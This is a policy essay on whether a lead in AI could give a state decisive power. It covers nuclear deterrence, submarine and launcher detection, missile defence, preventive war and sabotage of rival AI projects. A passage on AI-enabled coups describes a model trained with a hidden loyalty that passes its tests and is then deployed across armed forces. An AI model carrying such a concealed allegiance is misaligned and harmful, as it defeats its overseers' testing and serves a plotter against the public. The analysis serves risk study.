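Other developers soon matched the original capability, at least in tests. By 1 September, less than five months after the announcement, OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. By late October China had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, the model that had been far behind in July. A test score does not prove that a model is as useful as Mythos in a real operation, and Anthropic had also improved its own models by then.

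Nothing public suggests that Mythos let the United States disable another country's defences, but that is weak evidence, because a successful intelligence operation would be secret. Such an advantage would not last, because once a company fixes a flaw, nobody can use it, including the NSA. To win a war this way, a country would have to save up flaws in many enemy systems and use them all at once, while the enemy's own AI searched for the same flaws. It would also have to get into military networks that are not connected to the internet.

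Mythos is a fair test of how much a few months' lead matters when AI progresses at about twice its old pace. If AI progressed at five times the old pace, a five-month lead would equal more than two years of earlier progress and might give the leader much more than a better way to find bugs.

### Who would actually hold the lead?

In the United States, private companies own the best models, so the government might not control an American lead, although people usually talk as if it would. The companies know much more about their unreleased systems than officials or outside evaluators do. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, but the government has shown that it can decide who may use Mythos. If AI research sped up sharply inside one company, the company and the government might disagree about who controlled the result.

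A small group inside either could also try to take power for itself. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse orders or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check.

A leader or small group could use AI to seize power in at least three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A company executive or an insider could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which the armed forces would then deploy after it passed its tests. Or a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design new weapons.

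A would-be dictator would still need control of physical force. As long as people carry the weapons and several companies have similar models, a plot would have many chances to fail. The danger grows as armies automate and as one developer gets further ahead of the rest. A model with a hidden loyalty to the plotter is especially worrying because, if the armed forces all used copies of it, a large part of them could come under the plotter's control at once.

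Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes this problem worse, because a government trying to reach superintelligence first would work quickly and in secret, with little public say. They think an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. That prediction seems too strong, because Congress, the courts and rival companies could all act before one group had overwhelming power, though only if they knew what was happening.

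Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful AI for several groups that can watch each other. These measures conflict with the secrecy a leader needs to stay ahead. Each additional group with access to a model gives foreign spies another place to steal it from, but if only a few people have access, hardly anyone can notice if they misuse it.

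## Would nuclear weapons and other limits stop a leader from dominating?

A country far ahead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The United States could have better models, more robots and a much larger economy than China, and still lose several cities if it tried to overthrow the Chinese government. To dominate a nuclear power, a leader would first have to take away that power's ability to retaliate. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world unless AGI can do this, in which case the danger is grave whoever wins.

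### Why is a nuclear power so hard to conquer?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to remove this obstacle. His chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts from Schelling's account of what made nuclear weapons revolutionary. Besides being enormously destructive, they let a state devastate an enemy's population without defeating its army first. A country losing badly on the battlefield can therefore still punish the winner.

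Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not enabled the United States to stop its weapons programme. Nuclear weapons may not be the only reason for this security, because North Korea can also bombard Seoul with ordinary missiles, and nobody invaded it in the decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. Still, the example suggests that a country whose economy outgrew all the others would not automatically be able to conquer them.

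Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. A country that leads in AI might therefore prevail in a dispute over an island, but probably not in one that threatens a nuclear rival's survival. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

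A leader could escape this logic only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces or building a nearly perfect defence against them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, add a third possibility, cutting the links between a rival's leaders and its weapons. "The end of mutual assured destruction?", their essay in *Foreign Affairs*, is named after the situation in which each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. They told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 discussion of the essay that deterrence would probably survive, but that very sudden progress in AI could change this.

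### How good would a disarming strike have to be?

Suppose a country has 12 missile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 54%. Larger forces are much harder to wipe out:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 12 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 0.6% |
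| 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an average of only one would survive. But if the launchers are submarines, one may be enough to deter an attack, since Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The table assumes that destroying one launcher doesn't change the attacker's chance of destroying the next. If every shot were independent, firing twice at each launcher would raise the chance of destroying all 12 from 54% to 97%, because two shots with a 95% chance each give a 99.75% chance of a hit. But if the first shot missed because the attacker was aiming at a decoy, the second will miss too.

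Many failures in war have a shared cause like this. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has found a way to fool the attacker's whole tracking system, the attacker's chance of complete success is at most 90%, however accurate its missiles are. A shared failure on the defender's side helps the attacker. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30% chance of blocking every launch order until the attacker has hunted down all 100 launchers, and otherwise does nothing. The attacker's chance of complete success rises from 37% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.37, or about 56%. Command and control is a tempting target because one failure there could disable many weapons.

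Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and no one can test it realistically. An attacker could test some of the parts. The US Navy, for instance, can practise finding its own submarines, but it cannot practise on Chinese crews who know that a war has started.

Some strategists think a strike could be worthwhile even if a few enemy weapons survived it. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach American cities. As Winter-Levy explains, supporters of this approach see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Most academic specialists answer that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be too terrible to call a victory.

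This disagreement matters because AI could raise the share of an enemy's nuclear weapons that an attacker can destroy from, say, half to 90% long before that share reaches 100%. Fearon doubts that leaders would plan a surprise attack that would leave a tenth of the enemy's weapons intact. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

### Could AI find every submarine and mobile launcher?

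Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Increased shipping is also making the oceans noisier, which makes submarines harder to hear.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from many sources. Winter-Levy mentions sonar, satellite radar that might pick up the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and instruments that detect how its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine these sensors found.

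*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed technical case for worrying. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, together with satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. By his account, some lasers can detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

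A submarine could evade these methods by slowing down, diving deeper or staying under cloud. Radar can detect wakes only in certain conditions and only if the submarine is moving, and the lasers need clear weather. The attacker would also need underwater drones to track each submarine between sightings, and most of today's drones have limited endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where their own navies can hunt the drones. Defenders can also create false targets by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

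Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet ones did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking them, because they were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was somewhat slow to respond. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

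Missile launchers on trucks are probably easier for AI to find. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and pictures of the launchers China displays in public parades can be used to train software to recognise them.

How much faster image analysis helps an attacker depends on how far a mobile launcher can move before a missile arrives. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 km an hour, analysts take 20 minutes to identify it in an image, and the missile takes another 10 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was photographed, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI made the analysis almost instant, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it. But the launcher could still move during the missile's flight, so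 to hit it with a single warhead the attacker would need a missile that could change its aim on the way.

The defender has cheap ways to protect its mobile launchers, including faster trucks, tunnels, nets over roads and decoys. If it built three convincing decoys for every real launcher, the attacker would have four times as many targets to destroy. In wartime, the defender could also shoot down the attacker's satellites. However, *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that accurate non-nuclear weapons can now threaten missile silos as well, so an attacker might be able to save its nuclear warheads for other targets.

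Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that some of these search problems are too hard for any computer. His argument concerns sensor fusion, which means combining many sensors' readings into one picture. If ten identical trucks drive into a forest and ten drive out an hour later, there are more than 3.6 million ways to match the trucks that came out with those that went in. With twenty trucks, there are over two quintillion. Fearon, summarising Geist, says that even a quantum computer could not overcome the combination of missing information and complexity.

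Complexity seems the weaker part of this argument, because tracking software can find a good match without checking every possible one. Missing information is a harder limit. If no sensor recorded anything that distinguishes the ten trucks, no system, however intelligent, can identify the one carrying the missile, although an attacker with enough weapons could hit all ten. Winter-Levy agrees that the problems are very hard but is not sure they are impossible.

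Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. A defender could use it to design better decoys or feed false data to enemy sensors. The defender's AI might not need to be as good as the attacker's, since the attacker has to see through every deception and the defender needs only a few weapons to survive.

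### Could a cyberattack stop retaliation?

An attacker that could not find all the weapons might try to stop anyone from firing them. The American system of nuclear command and control has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or break into computer networks. Pimpale thinks that an outright takeover of a warning system is unlikely, but that models as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay it.

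Fearon's first answer is to disconnect important systems from outside networks, which is called an air gap. This protection is strong but not perfect. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. An attacker trying to disable a nuclear arsenal also has to get into many separate systems undetected and make its software work the first time, on networks it may know little about.

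Damage to communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact. The defender can also prepare for losing its leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leadership was gone. Such precautions are also dangerous in a crisis, but with them in place, cutting off a government might fail to prevent retaliation and might even trigger it.

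### Could missile defence stop the surviving weapons?

A first strike would make missile defence much easier. Suppose 100 launchers each have a 1% chance of surviving, each survivor fires one warhead, and the defence stops 80% of warheads. Each launcher then has only a 0.2% chance of hitting a city. The chance that no warhead gets through is 0.998^100, or 82%, compared with 37% without a defence. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others.

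Today's missile defences are nowhere near good enough to stop a nuclear attack by Russia or China. They have less than 30 minutes to find and destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States could probably stop a single missile, but a large attack with decoys would overwhelm its defences. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Washington was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

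AI could predict trajectories faster, help design lighter interceptors and get better at telling warheads from decoys. Learning to spot decoys would require good data on them, which rivals have strong reasons to hide. Rivals could also make their decoys behave misleadingly in missile tests they expect the United States to watch.

Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to missile defence is cost, and that a large lead in AI could remove it. In his example, if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country building missiles can easily outbuild the defence. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage. He expects that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make it possible to put tens of thousands of interceptors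 in orbit. The United States dropped that idea after the Cold War because of the expense and is now reviving it as Golden Dome.

His own evidence makes a tenfold cut look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending, and the rest goes on making and launching the product. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold cut, the remaining costs would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. AI could reduce them by doing some of the production work, such as quality control, and by making parts cheaper. But when a country builds tens of thousands of interceptors, research is a small share of the cost of each one, so automating it would save less than it would at a small rocket company.

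Another disadvantage of orbiting interceptors is that most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. If only one in fifty were close enough to stop a missile launched from a given place, the United States would need fifty more interceptors for each extra missile that China could launch from there at once. At $100,000 each, those fifty would cost $5 million, so the $1 million missile would again be cheaper than the defense against it.

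Even a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon lists other possibilities, including manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, weapons hidden on the seabed or in distant orbits, and small bombs that agents smuggle into enemy cities in advance. He also passes on a suggestion that countries worried about "transparent oceans" could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow.

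### Would the leader have enough time?

Most of these countermeasures take time, so much depends on whether the leader's AI improves faster than its rivals can respond. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see some threats coming, such as thousands of new satellites or large numbers of drones at sea. But if an AI suddenly became much better at analysing images the United States already had, other countries might not know. Such secret progress is more worrying than Golden Dome, because rivals cannot respond to a weakness they have not noticed.

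The leader would also need time to produce any new weapon and learn to use it. Fearon expects disagreements to add to the delay, because organisations with different interests would have to settle thousands of small decisions. Mueller, writing in the same collection, assumes that integrating AGI widely into a major economy and its armed forces would take more than a few years. Robots could shorten some of this delay, but a military is likely to be especially careful with a plan in which one mistake could lead to the loss of several cities.

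Rivals could use that time to copy or steal the technology. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then get the results through espionage and put them to better use. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach the main milestones too close together for the first to get there to reshape the world. This would be a poor assumption if AI research accelerated sharply inside one country.

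The enemy would also adapt on the battlefield. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that as drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming equipment and simple nets. An army using AGI would keep losing its best machines to enemy fire, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Weisiger also expects opponents to act unpredictably and look for the AI's blind spots. Like Fearon, he thinks AI will often help defenders, because an attacker has to come out into the open to take territory.

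### What did the American nuclear monopoly achieve?

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the world.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the West. In February 1948, communists with Soviet backing took power in Czechoslovakia. That June, Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it flew supplies into the city for months rather than force its way through on the ground.

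One reason was that the United States had few bombs, with 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force the country to surrender. Soviet troops could still have advanced quickly into Western Europe.

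American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. According to Winter-Levy, they did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The Soviet Union was also catching up faster than they realised. Spies inside the American bomb project had passed on its secrets, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Weeks before the Soviet Union tested it, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

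The case is strong evidence that a monopoly does not automatically bring domination and that a leader can badly misjudge how long its monopoly will last. It is less informative about a government that wanted to dominate and could produce its weapon quickly. The moral restraint might also be weaker next time. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could destroy a nuclear arsenal with small warheads and little fallout, killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate assumes that the strike works and that no surviving weapon hits a city.

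A country that disarmed its rivals might still struggle to control them. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often done badly against countries without nuclear weapons, and doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a country win everyday disputes. These examples are most relevant to occupying and governing a country. A leader with lower ambitions might only forbid its rivals to rebuild their arsenals and bomb them if they tried, which would take much less political control.

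### Would these limits hold against a superintelligence?

All these limits come from technology and institutions that people understand, and a superintelligence might find a way around them that nobody has imagined. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

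Fearon uses the name "AGI Calvinball" for arguments that answer each defense by giving the AI a new power, after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go along. For example, if a defender disconnects its command system, someone can suppose that the AI brainwashes the people who run it, and if a defender smuggles bombs past a missile shield, that the AI finds every smuggler. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that can control minds, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if one existed. He also thinks that if people took such unlimited powers seriously, the rational response would be to stop everyone from developing them, by force if necessary. He sees little sense in racing to get them first, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

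This argument explains why planning against unlimited powers is pointless, but it does not show that a superintelligence would lack the more limited powers needed to disarm China. Fearon therefore tries to identify things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict the result of a coin that a general flips in a private room. No one could predict the route of a submarine captain who chose it by flipping a coin, but a sensor could still detect the submarine.

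The limit most likely to last may be that a full test is impossible, because this applies to the leader who gives the order as well as to the AI. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with a stated certainty of 100%. The president would have to risk American cities on information that no one could fully check. He might still take that risk if the system had been right about everything else for years, or if he feared the consequences of waiting more.

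## Would a rival attack rather than be overtaken?

A country that fears a rival's AI could act before the rival is able to disarm it. If China's leaders thought the United States was a year away from a decisive lead, they could try to wreck the American project while China could still retaliate. American leaders could reason the same way about China. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Stokes wants officials to consider options as extreme as military strikes on Chinese data centres.

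### Why might a declining state prefer to fight now?

War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a bargain both would prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising state can promise generous terms today but cannot commit to honoring them once it is stronger, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

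In Fearon's model, A is rising, B is declining, and they divide something worth 1 each year, such as territory or influence. A would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. War costs B an amount *c*, and B values next year's benefits at δ times this year's. The most A can offer this year is everything. In later years A will offer only just enough to keep B from fighting. B therefore prefers war now if

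δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from 40% to 90%, δ is 0.9, and a conventional war would cost B 0.5. The left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.005, so B attacks. At this δ, a benefit of 1 every year is worth 10 today, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to B. Peace is worth at most 1.45, because even if B got everything this year, it would get only 0.05 a year after that.

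Suppose the war has a probability *q* of turning nuclear, and that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for B, or ten times everything at stake. Fighting now is then worth 5.5 − 100*q* to B. Unless *q* is tiny, B can no longer credibly threaten to fight later, so A could eventually take everything, and peace is worth at most 1 to B. B still prefers war if *q* is below 4.5%. At 10%, fighting is worth −4.5, and B would rather let A dominate it. Nuclear weapons therefore make preventive war much less attractive, but they don't rule it out if leaders think they can keep the risk of escalation very low.

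B's decision also depends on *b*, its estimate of the chance that A will overtake and exploit it. A's true prospects affect the decision only through this estimate. Suppose B would keep 60% of the stake, worth 6, if A never overtook and exploited it. Waiting is then worth 6 − 5*b*. If the risk of nuclear war is 3%, B attacks only if *b* is above 70%. If the risk is 1%, B attacks if *b* is above 30%.

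The speed of the change matters too. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so much that the rising state's concessions today can't make up for it. If A's chance of winning rose by one percentage point a year, A could offset each year's change with a small concession. An intelligence explosion would shift power too quickly for A to do this.

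Leaders may also misjudge the current balance of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing its enemy had already broken into its computer systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

### What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project has options short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that if every state expects this, none will dare to make such a bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. They think it already exists, because AI projects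 are fairly easy to sabotage.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might first spy on its rival's project, then secretly spoil training runs, then launch larger cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of leading researchers and, as the most extreme step, a nuclear explosion high above the United States whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the country. Starting small warns the rival and leaves time to negotiate.

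The threat of sabotage deters a developer only if rivals can notice a dangerous project in time and damage it. The developer must also believe that rivals would do so, but would leave it alone if it held back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are vulnerable enough today because the biggest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most developers have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To maintain deterrence, they want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, let each other verify their work, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

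Despite its name, MAIM is very different from nuclear deterrence, in which a secure second strike makes a first attack pointless. MAIM works only if a first attack on an AI project would succeed. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it differs from nuclear deterrence, but they want it only to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

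### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that anyone could say where the red line is. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a developer can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without people. That line already looks blurry, because OpenAI's agents carry out many research tasks unaided while people choose what to work on. An outsider would find it very hard to tell when the people no longer made a difference to the research.

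Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since other countries may have had different reasons for leaving the grid alone. The comparison is also imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research in private.

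Rivals might also notice too late. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, who examines the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. Even months may not be enough for a rival to be sure that this is happening. METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic with access to its data, and they could only estimate within a wide range how much its progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and it would have to persuade its government to risk a war on that basis.

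It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild its data centres, train its models elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But a saboteur might not need to hit them all, because Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026 and a six-month delay could wipe out much of the American lead. Russia is too far behind to benefit in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

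Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a more basic objection: the threat gives a developer little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives in or its rivals attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can aim the threat at especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated research, so that a developer who avoids them keeps everything else. This is a good answer if the developer trusts its rivals to limit the threat to those methods. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a developer determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

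The saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, as B does in the example when *q* is 10%.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, a much more dangerous outcome. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the theory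 could fail by leading to war, as well as because nobody acts on it.

Mazarr and his colleagues warn that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would be this tense anyway. They are probably right that spies and military hackers would target a rival's AI whatever the official doctrine. Still, a government that had publicly promised to sabotage such projects would find it harder to do nothing when the evidence was ambiguous.

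### How often have states attacked a rival's programme?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and concludes that the probability is low. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI would be stronger than its rival and would know what the technology could do, while a state without it would have to guess. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial counterexample, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

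Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives other reasons to expect restraint. If China plans to steal American results rather than reach AGI first, an attack would destroy the research its spies hoped to take. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. And most leaders avoid wars they know to be very risky.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. China had tested its first atomic bomb less than five years earlier. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. Its premier met his Chinese counterpart in September, and border talks began the next month. The case shows that a much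 stronger state could threaten a small nuclear power's arsenal during a border conflict and still decide not to attack. It does not prove that Chinese weapons deterred Soviet leaders, who may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad while Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid made Saddam Hussein much more committed to building a bomb and led him to start a secret programme to do so. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate, and Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Keeping quiet probably helped both governments avoid a war.

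The Stuxnet worm is the best precedent for sabotaging AI. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, though neither has admitted this. It probably wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but it only delayed Iran, which replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Israel and the United States later decided that they needed more than a delay, and in June 2025 they bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

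These cases support Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about open war between nuclear powers. They are less reassuring about covert attacks, which have been easier to deny and less likely to provoke retaliation. The danger from AI may also be greater than in these cases. Soviet leaders in 1969 did not expect China's small arsenal to let it dominate them, but a government that feared a rival's decisive lead might accept a much greater risk.

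Data centres are now targets in war. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes them as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses Amazon's systems for some of its computing, including running Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of this computing.

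Iran's strikes weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's arguments, that governments consider missile attacks on data centres unacceptable. But Iran was already at war, and it attacked two countries without nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power.

### Could Taiwan's chip plants become a target?

China could also try to slow American AI by cutting off its supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and China could blockade Taiwan without bombing anything. American export controls keep many of the best chips out of China, so China would lose less advanced computing power than the United States if production stopped.

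Attacking Taiwan would be a poor way for China to avoid being overtaken. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the American lead in compute would stop growing but not disappear for years. China also depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips, and an attack could bring the United States into the war. In Fearon's terms, China would suffer badly and might not prevent the shift in power it feared.

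AI is more likely to make a war over Taiwan worse than to cause one. Mueller notes that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force it to give in, whatever started the war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem much less outlandish once fighting had begun.

Taiwan's defenders could also destroy the chip plants themselves. In a 2021 article, *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan to do this if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain from conquest. China would probably struggle to run captured plants anyway, because they need foreign machines, parts and engineers. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. This reduces the damage China could do by attacking Taiwan, but it may also give Washington slightly less reason to defend the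 island.

### How could a leader make an attack less likely?

Mueller describes three ways to avert preventive attacks. The first, which he calls "protect and preempt", is to make them unlikely to succeed. The leading country can hide its AI facilities, strengthen them or build spares, but it has to pay for all this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Protection also deters poorly when an attempt costs almost nothing, because even a cyberattack with a 1% chance of success may seem worth trying. The leading country could instead destroy its rival's means of attack first, but that might start the war it was trying to prevent.

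The second approach, "threaten and respond", is to promise retaliation. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably discourage a large attack on either country's AI industry, but few people would believe a nuclear threat against someone who had quietly corrupted a training run. A threat to damage the attacker's own AI in return may be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its project to stop the leader's. Threats of retaliation also won't deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

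Mueller's third approach, "reassure and reward", is to make peace more attractive to the rival. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war partly because their alternatives looked so bad. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race for AGI decisively might feel the same way. The leading country could share some of the technology or let its rival see more of what it was doing. But states judge each other more by actions than by words, so a country racing as fast as possible would struggle to convince its rival that it was harmless.

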